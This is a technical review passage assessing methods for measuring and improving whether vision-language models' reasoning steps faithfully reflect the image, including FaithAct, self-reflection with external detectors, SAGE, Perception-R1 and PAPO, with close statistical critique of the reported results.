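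HVRR never checks whether a visual claim is true, so it does not measure hallucination in the usual sense. If a reasoning chain correctly describes a normal liver and the answer stays "yes" when the image is swapped for another normal liver, the response counts as hallucinated. A response that makes a false claim is not counted if the answer changes. HVRR is closer to a test of behavioural faithfulness, though a limited one because the researchers change the image and not the claim. They describe a manual audit of 50 wrong answers per model but report no results from it.

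HVRR also adds little to the other measures. If visual claims were unrelated to whether the answer changed, HVRR for the three models would be about 35%, 37% and 42%, close to the actual 38%, 40% and 43%. HVRR therefore mostly reflects how often the models make visual claims and how often their answers stay the same.

Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes the 38 to 43% in its summary as a share of visual claims, but according to the formula it is a share of all responses. Among responses with a visual claim, the answer stayed the same 53 to 61% of the time.

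In one example from the study, the researchers asked whether a liver was normal, first with an abdominal CT scan and then with a chest X-ray. The text-trained model's answer acknowledged that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, but still described the liver as normal in size and shape. These measures are meant to detect this kind of failure. The image-trained model answered that it could not reach a definite conclusion from the X-ray, so it made better use of the image here despite having the lower average Image Sensitivity.

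These findings may not extend beyond medical benchmarks. In the follow-up, replacing an image with a very similar one with a different correct answer lowered the scores of four related models by at most 6.5 points on medical questions, but by 48 to 61 points on general ones. Either the medical questions are easier to answer from text, or the models read medical images too poorly for the replacement to matter. All the models had at most 7 billion parameters.

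### The earlier debate about visual grounding

Researchers debated a similar question before models wrote long reasoning chains. In visual question answering (VQA), an answer is visually grounded if it depends on the relevant part of the image. VQA models could score well without grounding by learning which answers usually go with which questions. To expose this, researchers built VQA-CP, a dataset in which the usual answers differ between the training and test questions. For example, if most bananas in the training questions were yellow, most in the test questions might be green.

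Two methods, HINT and SCR, trained models to respond more strongly to image regions that people considered relevant. They raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points, which seemed to show that better grounding improved accuracy. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this by repeating the training with irrelevant and random regions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test.

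| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing during training | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The choice of regions made almost no difference. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that HINT and SCR worked by making the model rely less on the answer patterns in the training data. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and to 75.9% with SCR. On VQAv2, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. A model trained with a simple penalty that used no image regions reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP.

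Training on relevant regions improved grounding somewhat. With HINT, 29.8% of the right answers depended most on a relevant region, and with SCR 19.8% did. Both shares were higher than after training on irrelevant or random regions, but accuracy was the same. An increase in accuracy after grounding training is therefore evidence that grounding caused it only if a control with meaningless regions does not produce the same increase.

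*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) later introduced a method that passed this control. It trains a model to answer from the relevant regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only irrelevant regions, and to ignore changes to them. It also aligns the regions the model uses with those that people marked. The method improved accuracy by up to 4.7 points over earlier methods on one dataset with shifted answer patterns, and random regions did not produce the improvement.

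Ying and colleagues also examined explanations that highlight the image regions behind an answer. Answers were more accurate when the explanation both matched the regions people had marked and reflected what the model had used, but not when it only matched the marked regions. By analogy, correct perception steps in a reasoning chain would improve accuracy only if the answer depends on them.

### The test affects the strength of the link

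*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) argues that the debate was hard to settle because models could answer many test questions without grounding. On an ideal test, a right answer would require both good grounding and correct reasoning, so some well-grounded answers would still be wrong because the reasoning failed.

They measured how far real tests fall short of this. The table gives the percentage of questions in each category for UpDn, an older VQA model that writes no reasoning chain. The first two rows use the GQA-CP-large dataset. The phi coefficients can be calculated from the paper's numbers, but the paper doesn't report them.

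| Test | Good grounding, right | Good grounding, wrong | Bad grounding, right | Bad grounding, wrong | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual answers as in training | 18.7 | 5.7 | 45.9 | 29.8 | 0.14 |
| Usual answers changed | 14.9 | 8.5 | 29.7 | 46.9 | 0.21 |
| Objects changed (GQA-AUG) | 12.6 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 69.0 | 0.49 |

On both versions of GQA-CP-large, most right answers had bad grounding. Reich and Schultz therefore built GQA-AUG, which keeps the question but changes the relevant object, for instance from a cat to a dog, so that the correct answer changes. On GQA-AUG, right answers with bad grounding were rare, and the link between grounding and accuracy was much stronger.

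They then improved grounding by giving several models more consistent information about the relevant objects during training. On the original questions behind GQA-AUG, UpDn's share of well-grounded answers rose from 34.0% to 42.9%, but its accuracy rose only from 40.1% to 41.7%. On the changed questions, that share rose from 27.3% to 66.3% and accuracy rose from 16.3% to 64.4%.

The model in this experiment received written descriptions of objects instead of pixels. The experiment changed those descriptions and measured grounding, not whether perception steps were true. But modern benchmarks may hide the benefit of better perception in a similar way. Asadi and colleagues found that even frontier models can answer many benchmark questions without the image. Correcting a model's perception steps may have little effect on its score on those questions, even if it would matter on questions that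 require the image.

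## Checking and rewriting steps during generation

Several methods correct false perception steps while the model is responding, without further training, so researchers can check whether the answers improve too. FaithAct, from Li, Xu and colleagues, and a self-reflection procedure from Uppaal and colleagues both use a detector to flag steps that the image does not support, and the model then rewrites them. Both use open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. SAGE, from *SPD-Faith Bench*, has the same goal but adjusts the model's internal computation instead of checking sentences.

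### How FaithAct rewrites a chain

FaithAct uses the two object checks behind the chain score $F_{\text{chain}}$ as tools. In the published algorithm, the vision-language model writes a complete draft, and a helper language model extracts the objects the draft names. Each object then goes through these operations:

- Poll runs the existence check.
- Ground runs the GroundingDINO check and returns the boxes with their confidences.
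- Select accepts the object if its combined confidence is high enough. Otherwise, Abstain rejects it.
- Count returns the number of reliable boxes for an accepted object.

The model then receives the question, its own draft and the tool results, and writes a new response. The prompt instructs it to use only objects that the tools confirmed, to add no new objects or descriptions, and to begin every step with an object.

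In their main text, Li, Xu and colleagues describe a stricter procedure, which they call "verify-as-you-generate". It checks each step $s_t$ as the model produces it, and the step enters the chain only if

$$F_{\text{step}}(s_t) \ge c$$

where $c$ is a minimum score. The algorithm contains no such test. It rewrites the whole draft once, whatever the draft's score, and returns the result without checking it again. The paper also gives no value for $c$.

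The difference matters for the chain about the yellow bicycle. With FaithAct, the model correctly reports a black bicycle and two cars. The tools could have supplied the number of cars, because the extraction ignores the word "no" and lists "cars" as an object to check. But none of the tools detects colours, so the stricter procedure would have kept the false step about the bicycle. The algorithm has the model rewrite everything, so it could read the colour again.

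### Higher chain scores, similar answers

The table shows the average $F_{\text{chain}}$ over four benchmarks, in percent. Visual Abstract Thinking and Grounded-CoT are other ways of making a model use visual evidence, and ReAct alternates reasoning with tool use.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | 48.2 | 46.6 | 45.7 | 46.8 |
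| Visual Abstract Thinking | 44.6 | 47.3 | 44.8 | 45.6 |
| Grounded-CoT | 53.4 | 33.0 | 46.3 | 44.2 |
| ReAct | 47.6 | 48.1 | 48.6 | 48.1 |
| FaithAct | 58.9 | 56.9 | 51.7 | 55.9 |

FaithAct has the highest average for every model. The improvement of "up to 24%" claimed in its abstract appears to be the gap between FaithAct and Grounded-CoT on InternVL3. On that model, Grounded-CoT did much worse than ordinary step-by-step prompting, and FaithAct's gain over ordinary prompting is about 10 points.

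The next table shows the chain scores next to the answer results. Each arrow goes from step-by-step prompting to FaithAct. The MMHal rating is the score from the MMHal hallucination benchmark, and higher is better.

| Model | $F_{\text{chain}}$, RealWorldQA | Accuracy, RealWorldQA | $F_{\text{chain}}$, MMHal | Rating, MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.1 → 57.2 | 70.1 → 74.5 | 53.3 → 66.5 | 3.40 → 3.48 |
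| InternVL3-8B | 44.2 → 57.4 | 70.8 → 71.2 | 53.2 → 61.7 | 3.61 → 3.58 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 52.3 → 58.1 | 68.1 → 67.8 | 30.6 → 39.9 | 3.41 → 3.46 |

Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose by 4.4 points, while the other two models' accuracy changed by no more than half a point. Li, Xu and colleagues do not say how many questions they used, but Qian and colleagues drew 700 from the same benchmark. With 700 questions, Qwen2.5-VL's gain would be a net 31 more right answers. Chance would be unlikely to explain that gain if fewer than about 250 answers changed between right and wrong, which is probably the case because the same model answered the same questions both times. The gain is therefore likely to be real for this model.

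The MMHal results cast doubt on the claim that FaithAct reduces hallucination. Li, Xu and colleagues base this claim on $F_{\text{chain}}$, which rose by 9 to 13 points, but the benchmark's own rating changed by at most 0.08 and fell for InternVL3. Even with 1,000 questions and a standard deviation of only 1 point in the ratings, a difference of 0.08 between two independent samples would be within sampling error. The chains could have become more faithful without affecting the responses that MMHal rates, but these ratings do not confirm that they did.

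FaithAct gives the model object counts and locations from a specialised detector, so some of the accuracy gain may come from this information and not from more faithful reasoning. Having the model rewrite its draft without any tool results, or with wrong ones, could separate the two causes, but Li, Xu and colleagues report neither control.

The preserved accuracy could be evidence against their hypothesis that behavioural faithfulness follows from perceptual faithfulness. If rewriting substantially changes the reasoning chains but the answers stay as accurate, the answers may not have depended on the chains.

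### Scoring with the tools that guide the rewriting

FaithAct's largest gains are in a score based on the same two checks it uses when rewriting steps, so any mistake in the checks affects both the reasoning chain and its evaluation.

Suppose a set of drafts names 100 objects, of which 80 are in the images and 20 are not. The checks accept 72 of the real objects and 5 of the false ones, so 77% pass. If the model rewrites its drafts using only the accepted objects, 100% will pass, a gain of 23 points. The share of objects that are actually in the images rises by only about 14 points, from 80% to 72/77, or about 94%. The pass rate also doesn't reflect the loss of eight real objects.

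When Li, Xu and colleagues replaced GroundingDINO in FaithAct with SAM3, a newer model that finds objects from a text description, performance fell by about 5% on RealWorldQA and by more on MMHal. The measure is apparently $F_{\text{chain}}$, although the figure's caption calls it accuracy. They suggest that FaithAct needs a tool specialised in localisation. But $F_{\text{chain}}$ still used GroundingDINO, so chains rewritten with SAM3 would score lower wherever the two tools disagreed, even if SAM3 was right. Human labels for the rewritten chains would show whether SAM3 made them less faithful.

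FaithAct's required format may also raise the score. Under this format, the model starts every step with an object, whereas ordinary chains include steps that draw conclusions and may name few visible objects. Li, Xu and colleagues found the largest improvement in later steps, and link this to earlier evidence that long chains become less reliable. The format could produce the same pattern, because a model is most likely to draw conclusions in later steps.

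Given this overlap, a mean of 55.9% is surprisingly low. If the models had used only confirmed objects, as instructed, nearly every object would have passed and $F_{\text{chain}}$ would have been close to 100%. The models may have often ignored the instruction, or steps without objects may have received a score of zero.

Shorter chains explain at most part of the gain. On MMHal, FaithAct reduced the average length of Qwen2.5-VL's chains from 200 tokens to 113, which could remove mentions of real objects along with false ones. On POPE, $F_{\text{chain}}$ rose from 45.2% to 56.9% even though the average length hardly changed.

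### A proof that assumes its conclusion

Besides the mistake about dropped steps described earlier, the proof that FaithAct chains score at least as high as ReAct chains has a larger problem. It assumes that every revision of a step leaves its score the same or higher:

$$F_{\text{step}}(s_t^{(k+1)}) \ge F_{\text{step}}(s_t^{(k)})$$

Here $k$ counts the revisions. The proof also assumes that FaithAct's first version of each step has the same score as the corresponding ReAct step. If both methods start from the same scores and FaithAct can never lower one, its final scores must be at least as high as ReAct's. The proof assumes that rewriting improves each step but does not show it.

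The algorithm does not guarantee this, because it never compares the new chain with the draft. The assumptions also did not hold in the paper's own experiments. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 averaged 59.2% with ReAct and 52.8% with FaithAct, which could not happen if the result held for every pair of chains.

### Self-reflection with an outside detector

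The procedure from Uppaal and colleagues comes closer to checking steps during generation. The model writes a reasoning chain, and the detector looks for the first perception step with an error that matters to the question. The model rewrites that sentence, with up to three attempts, and the detector checks each one. The model then discards everything it had written after the error and continues from the new sentence. This repeats until the detector flags nothing.

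Discarding the later text makes sense because it may depend on the error. But if all three attempts fail, the algorithm keeps the last version of the sentence and moves on, so a step that the detector labels false can stay in the chain.

Of 5,532 flagged steps, the model corrected 2,096 (38%) on the first attempt, 794 on the second and 425 on the third. The remaining 2,217 (40%) never passed the detector. The first-attempt figure contradicts Uppaal and colleagues' statement that one attempt corrects most unfaithful steps. They suggest that the model lacked the visual knowledge to correct the steps that never passed. If so, these errors came from perception rather than from reasoning that had drifted away from the image. Some of these steps may also have been true statements that the detector wrongly rejected.

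The corrected steps are harder to interpret. A model that describes a detail correctly when asked again may already have had the right visual information, which would point to a fault in the reasoning chain. But the prompt also indicates that the model's sentence is wrong, and the model can sometimes find the right one from that alone. If the detector rejects "the bicycle is yellow" and then "the bicycle is red", the model may try "black" next without using the image any better, and the final sentence is then true because the detector could recognise the colour.

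The detector has to be much stronger than the model it checks. Uppaal and colleagues tested several detectors on reasoning chains from ThinkLite-VL, using labels from Claude 4 Sonnet. Simple prompting had an F1 score of 30.8% for unfaithful steps, and the best of three methods that read the model's hidden states reached 25.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored far higher, partly because it is similar to Claude 4 Sonnet. The hidden-state methods had little training data beyond the first two steps of each chain, and a simple classifier trained on those early steps was clearly less accurate on later ones.

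### Nearly the same faithfulness, lower accuracy

The table shows how self-reflection affects the Unfaithful Perception Rate (UPR) and accuracy, both in percent. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the steps. The last column gives the net change in correct answers, calculated from the percentages.

| Model and benchmark (questions) | Detector | UPR | Accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP (300) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 | +14 |
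| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP (300) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8.4 → 2.1 | 35.0 → 32.0 | −9 |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP (300) | ThinkLite-VL itself | 8.4 → 6.5 | 35.0 → 33.3 | −5 |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP (300) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.8 → 2.3 | 50.7 → 47.7 | −9 |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP (300) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.2 → 1.4 | 41.3 → 41.7 | +1 |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP (300) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.9 → 3.1 | 30.7 → 37.3 | +20 |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro (2,200) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 | +90 |
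| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench (1,000) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 | +90 |

In the second row, with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, UPR fell almost as far as with Claude, but accuracy went down. This is reason to doubt Uppaal and colleagues' conclusion that grounding the steps strengthens overall performance. If fewer false steps were enough to produce more right answers, accuracy should have risen with both detectors.

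Sampling error limits what can be concluded from the MMVP rows. A net gain of 14 right answers would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 51 answers changed between right and wrong. The two detectors differ by 23 right answers, which would be significant if up to about 137 answers were right with one detector and wrong with the other. The gap between the detectors is therefore better established than the gain with Claude or the loss with Qwen.

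The gains on the two larger benchmarks are too big to be sampling error alone. The 4.1-point gain on MMEvalPro is about 3.5 standard errors, even if the two runs are treated as independent samples. HallusionBench needs more caution because it asks several questions about each image. *ClueTracer* (2026), which tests another method for reducing hallucination, reports that the full benchmark has 1,129 questions about 346 images. Even if the answers for each image were all right or all wrong, the 9-point gain would still be more than two standard errors. Uppaal and colleagues did not repeat these two tests with Qwen instead of Claude as the detector, so it is unclear whether the gains depend on Claude.

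The two detectors could produce similar UPR but different accuracy because Claude may have flagged the errors that determined the answer, while Qwen flagged less important ones. Qwen may also have rejected true steps, causing the model to replace a useful observation with a vaguer but true one. For example, replacing "the bicycle is black" with "there is a bicycle" would not increase UPR, but it would remove evidence needed for the answer.

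A stronger detector also gives the model more information. If a question has two possible answers and the detector rejects a sentence supporting one, the model can infer the other. With four options, three correct rejections leave only one. In that case, Claude would improve accuracy because it perceives the image better than ThinkLite-VL does and its verdicts convey part of what it perceives.

The pattern across models is consistent with this. On MMVP, models that started with lower accuracy gained more. MM-Eureka started lowest, at 30.7%, and gained the most, while OpenVLThinker started highest, at 50.7%, and gained the least. Accuracy gains were smallest where UPR fell most. Four models are too few to rule out chance, but there is no sign here that larger improvements in faithfulness lead to larger gains in accuracy.

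The low starting scores suggest that rewriting may also have raised accuracy by making answers easier to extract. Ocean-R1 scored 41.3% here, but up to 62.7% on MMVP in the study of vision-aligned latent reasoning described earlier. The two studies may have used different prompts or ways of extracting the chosen option, and some answers here may have failed because of their format.

Researchers could isolate the value of timing by letting Claude choose which step to rewrite, but telling the model only to describe the part of the image that step covers again, and accepting its first attempt. They could also have Claude answer the questions itself, to see how much of Claude's ability its verdicts pass on to the model.

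The fall in UPR is less circular than the rise in $F_{\text{chain}}$, because the detector and the judge are different models. Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 may miss the same errors, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which comes from another developer, brought UPR almost as low. However, Uppaal and colleagues had people label only ordinary chains, not rewritten ones. A rewritten step has already passed a detector, so any remaining errors are more likely to be ones that judge models miss.

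### When strict checking removes a right answer

*VERDICT* (2026) uses verification agents to check each reasoning step and requires no training. The paper gives two examples in which checking turns a right answer into a wrong one. In one, the question is about whether two windows have blinds. The unassisted model finds a white blind that partly covers the left window. When the agents press the model to be precise, it checks again, decides that it can't sufficiently confirm the partly visible blind, and counts none.

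In the other example, the question is about the relative positions of a notebook and a step stool, but the stool is not in the picture. The unassisted model reasons that a stool would stand on the floor, below a notebook at table height, and answers correctly. With VERDICT, the model does not compare the two because the stool is missing, and it answers incorrectly.

Rejecting the step about the blind removes a correct perception, while the one about the stool is an inference that relied on general knowledge, which a strict visual check can mistake for a hallucination. Rejecting steps like these could explain lower accuracy in chains with fewer false steps, though two examples do not show how often this happens.

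*A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification* (2026) also found that some checkers reduce accuracy. On 3DSRBench, a test of spatial reasoning, two critics (models trained to evaluate other models' output) lowered accuracy below that of the unassisted model, one of them by 3.4 points. The paper's own method, which checks for agreement between text and image without a trained critic, raised accuracy from 56.1% to 59.0%. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing well, but the comparison suggests that the choice of checker can determine whether accuracy rises or falls.

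*See It, Say It, Sorted* (2026) checks the chain during decoding, as FaithAct's main text describes. It keeps a written list of visual evidence to guide each step, and a separate module extracts more from the image when the list is insufficient. The paper reports improvements of 13.7% in RH-AUC, which scores only answers, and 16.5% to 29.5% on TreeBench, a visual reasoning test.

All published results for FaithAct, self-reflection and SAGE come from the teams that developed them. *SPD-Faith Bench* cites FaithAct but does not include it in its comparison.

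### SAGE

SAGE does not look for false sentences. It changes the model's computation as each token is generated, in three stages.

The first stage strengthens visual attention. In the shallow layers, it modifies the attention weights $A$ as follows:

$$A' = (1+\alpha)A_{\text{visual}} + (1-\alpha)A_{\text{system}} + A_{\text{user}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the visual tokens get 10% more weight and the system prompt gets 10% less, while the user's prompt keeps its weight. In deeper layers, the increase depends on how visual attention has changed since the previous token.

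The second stage compares what the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer add to the hidden state. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, SAGE multiplies the feed-forward contribution by 0.9. The aim is to stop learned expectations from overriding the image.

In the third stage, SAGE hides the image regions that both attract attention and support the words the model is writing. It then compares each word's score with the full image, $L_{\text{main}}$, to its score with the masked one, $L_{\text{aux}}$:

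$$L_{\text{final}} = L_{\text{main}} + \eta\,\max(L_{\text{main}} - L_{\text{aux}},\,0)$$

The strength $\eta$ is 0.5. Suppose the model is generating the bicycle's colour, and "yellow" scores 3.0 and "black" 2.8 with the full image. When the bicycle is hidden, "yellow" falls only to 2.9 but "black" falls to 1.0. The adjusted scores are 3.05 for "yellow" and 3.7 for "black", so the model outputs "black". This adjustment works when "yellow" comes from a language prior. If the vision encoder had blended the bus's colour into the bicycle, hiding the bicycle would also lower the score for "yellow", and SAGE could reinforce the error.

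The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 1,000 image pairs with several differences. Both measures are percentages, and higher is better. The consistency ratio compares the model's answers to two opposite questions, and Difference Reasoning Faithfulness is the share of described differences that are real.

| Method | Consistency ratio | Difference Reasoning Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 38.2 | 29.5 |
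| Self-refinement | 37.5 | 27.7 |
| VCD, an earlier contrastive method | 39.4 | 31.2 |
| Zoom-Refine, which zooms in on details | 39.7 | 31.5 |
| SAGE, first stage | 39.1 | 30.5 |
| SAGE, first two stages | 40.3 | 30.9 |
| SAGE, all stages | 43.8 | 33.7 |

Self-refinement, in which the model criticises and revises its own response, lowered both scores. This is consistent with Uppaal and colleagues, who found a small benefit when ThinkLite-VL acted as its own detector. A model that misread the image often has no better information when it checks itself.

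Most of SAGE's improvement came with the third stage. Stronger visual attention alone added only 1 point to Difference Reasoning Faithfulness, which fits the earlier evidence that low attention is at most part of the problem. But the researchers did not test the third stage without the other two, so the order of the stages may affect these results.

SAGE avoids the circularity of FaithAct's evaluation because it uses neither GPT-4o, which judges the descriptions, nor the annotators' list of differences. With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error on a gain of 4.2 points would be at most 4.4 points if the runs were independent. The actual error is probably smaller because both runs used the same pairs.

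A greater concern is that the researchers show $\eta = 0.5$ gives the best results on *SPD-Faith Bench* and then report their main results with that setting on the same benchmark. Difference Reasoning Faithfulness was 31.2% at $\eta = 0.25$ and 30.7% at $\eta = 0.75$, a gain of less than 2 points at either setting. At $\eta = 1$, the score fell to 25.6%, below that of the unmodified model. Setting $\eta$ to zero should give the same result as the first two stages alone, but the paper reports 29.9% in one table and 30.9% in another. Differences of about 1 point may therefore be due to variation between runs.

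SAGE also reduced hallucination in image descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 51.0% to 42.3%, while the share of real objects mentioned rose from 75.2% to 81.8%, so the model did not reduce its errors simply by saying less. AGLA, an existing method, reached 43.0% and 78.9% on these measures, so SAGE's advantage over it is small. On POPE's yes-or-no questions, SAGE raised accuracy from 79.8% to 86.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 86.4% to 89.4% for Qwen2-VL-7B.

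### The cost of checking

FaithAct takes much longer than ordinary step-by-step prompting. Li, Xu and colleagues measured the average time per chain for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in seconds.

| Benchmark | Step-by-step prompting | FaithAct |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 10.73 | 18.85 |
| RealWorldQA | 4.65 | 14.04 |
| MMHal | 5.59 | 16.48 |
| POPE | 3.41 | 14.72 |

On RealWorldQA, the time tripled although the final chains were almost the same length. If the draft and the rewritten chain each take about as long as an ordinary chain, extracting and checking objects takes the remaining 4.7 seconds.

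Self-reflection has to call a large outside model repeatedly. The counts of corrected and uncorrected steps imply about 11,600 attempts at rewriting, or 2.1 for each flagged step. Of these attempts, 57% went to steps that never passed. Uppaal and colleagues call the procedure relatively efficient because most successful corrections come early, but this leaves out the computation used on the failures. SAGE needs no outside model, but it runs the vision-language model a second time on the masked image for each token and requires access to that model's internal states.

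A fair test of accuracy would give ordinary prompting the same computing time as FaithAct. In the time FaithAct takes on RealWorldQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B could write three independent reasoning chains and choose the most common answer. Sammani and colleagues found that this kind of voting raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on RealWorldQA by 3.3 points over a single chain. This gain is larger than FaithAct's for two of its three models, though voting doesn't correct false steps within a chain.

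## Training models to reason from what they see

Rewriting false steps during generation takes extra time on every question, and self-reflection also needs a detector much stronger than the model. Training could instead teach a model to write true perception steps. The usual training method doesn't aim for this, because it rewards only the final answer.

### Why a reward for the answer can reinforce false steps

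Many reasoning-trained models learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of a response is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

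Training makes every token in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The table shows four invented reasoning chains for the question "How many cars are there?" about the bicycle photograph, which contains a bus and two cars.

| Chain | Perception steps | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one car on the left, one on the right | True | Two | 1 | +1 |
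| B: one car on the left, and the bus is a car | One false | Two | 1 | +1 |
| C: one car on the left, one on the right, "so three" | True | Three | 0 | −1 |
| D: no cars | False | None | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces B's false statement about the bus as strongly as A's true statements. It also makes C's true statements less likely, even though C's only mistake was in the addition.

The answer reward can still favour faithful chains on average. In the earlier invented set of 100 chains, 80% of the faithful chains and 60% of the unfaithful ones had right answers. If all 100 were scored as one group, the average advantage would be 0.14 for faithful chains and −0.32 for unfaithful ones. But if a model can guess the answer equally well with faithful or unfaithful chains, the reward does not train perception. That may have happened in the medical study described earlier, where training on right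 answers made the model's answers less sensitive to the image.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, looked for this effect in two models trained on geometry problems with a reward for correct answers. Annotators read the reasoning chains for 50 problems to find perception errors that mattered to the solution.

| Model | Right answers | Chains without such an error | Right answers despite such an error |
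|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19 | 19 | 4 |
| After answer-only training | 28 | 23 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 22 | 11 |
| After answer-only training | 38 | 24 | 15 |

The number of right answers rose by 8 or 9, but the number of reasoning chains with sound perception rose by only 2 to 4. Xiao and colleagues conclude that this training fails to improve perception, because the perception increase was not statistically significant for either model, but the test was too weak to establish this. For each model, perception changed between right and wrong on only six problems, so the result could have been significant only if all six had changed in the same direction.

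### A reward for stating visual facts

Perception-R1, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, gives the model a second reward for perception. Gemini 2.5 Pro first solves the training problems, and the researchers keep the 1,442 solutions with right answers. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B, then extracts a list of visual facts from each solution, such as the length of a line in a diagram. During training, the same text-only model checks which facts on the list the response states. If $o_j$ is 1 when the response states fact $j$ and 0 otherwise, the perception reward for a list of $m$ facts is

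$$r_v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} o_j$$

and the total reward is

$$r = 0.1\,r_f + 0.9\,r_a + 0.7\,r_v + r_p$$

Here $r_f$ rewards the required format, $r_a$ rewards a right answer, and $r_p$ penalises repetition. Suppose the list for the photograph contains the car on the left and the car on the right, and all four chains follow the format without repetition.

| Chain | Facts stated | Total reward | Advantage |
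|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 1.70 | +1.18 |
| B | 1 of 2 | 1.35 | +0.60 |
| C | 2 of 2 | 0.80 | −0.31 |
| D | 0 of 2 | 0.10 | −1.47 |

The reward now separates A from B and C from D. But B's advantage is still positive, so training reinforces the statement that the bus is a car, though less strongly.

Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way raised its average accuracy on eight benchmarks to 53.0%, compared with 50.6% for the answer reward alone. Part of the gain came from the repetition penalty. With that penalty but no perception reward, the average was 51.7%, so the perception reward added about 1.4 points.

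On the 50 annotated problems, Perception-R1 fixed the original model's perception in 10 cases and damaged it in 2. That implies 30 reasoning chains with sound perception, compared with 22 for the original model and 24 after answer-only training. The improvement over the original model was significant (p = 0.04), but answer-only training is the fairer comparison, and the gain over it was 6 chains.

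Xiao and colleagues also cite better results on problems in MathVerse, a mathematics benchmark, that appear entirely inside an image. Perception-R1 scored 3 points higher than answer-only training on these problems. But it also gained 3 points on MathVerse as a whole, so this result doesn't suggest that perception in particular improved.

*VTPerception-R1* (2025) extends the approach with two more rewards, one for covering important facts in the question's text and one for consistency between the evidence, the reasoning and the answer.

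### Making the output depend on the image

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, propose a method called PAPO that needs no list of facts and no judge. It keeps the answer reward and adds a term to the training objective that compares the model's behaviour with the full image $I$ and a masked image $I_{\text{mask}}$, typically with 60% of its patches hidden:

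$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PAPO}} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I_{\text{mask}})\big] - \eta_1 H[\pi_\theta] - \eta_2 H[\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}]$$

$\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I)$ is the probability of response $o$ given question $q$ and image $I$. The KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much the two distributions differ, and training increases it. The last two terms discourage high entropy, which Wang and colleagues found to be an early sign of failed training.

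Suppose a model calls the bicycle "yellow" with a probability of 0.9 whether or not it can see the image. This word adds nothing to the divergence that the new term rewards. If the model calls the bicycle "black" with a probability of 0.9 for the full image and 0.3 for the masked one, the word does add to the divergence. But "yellow" would add just as much if the model had mistakenly taken the colour from the nearby bus and the word's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.3 under the mask. The term discourages reliance on language priors, but only the answer reward can distinguish accurate perception from misperception.

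The table gives average accuracy, in percent, with GRPO and with PAPO. The vision-dependent benchmarks are those that Wang and colleagues judged to require the image.

| Base model | All benchmarks | Vision-dependent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.9 → 49.9 | 43.0 → 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.8 → 61.7 | 54.1 → 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (Thinking) | 46.8 → 49.3 | 44.0 → 46.7 |

Much of the gain at 7 billion parameters comes from one test, counting objects in computer-generated scenes, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Without that test, the average gain over GRPO falls from 2.9 points to 1.3. The largest improvements in the abstract, 17.5% overall and 19.1% on vision-dependent tasks, are relative gains over a different training algorithm, DAPO. The 7-billion-parameter DAPO run collapsed in its later stages.

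Wang and colleagues also sorted 200 wrong responses from the 3-billion-parameter GRPO model by hand and attributed 67% to perception errors. With PAPO, perception errors fell by 30.5%. These counts are better evidence about perception than accuracy alone, but they include only wrong answers, so they would miss a chain like B, which has a false step and a right answer.

### Descriptions that can replace the image

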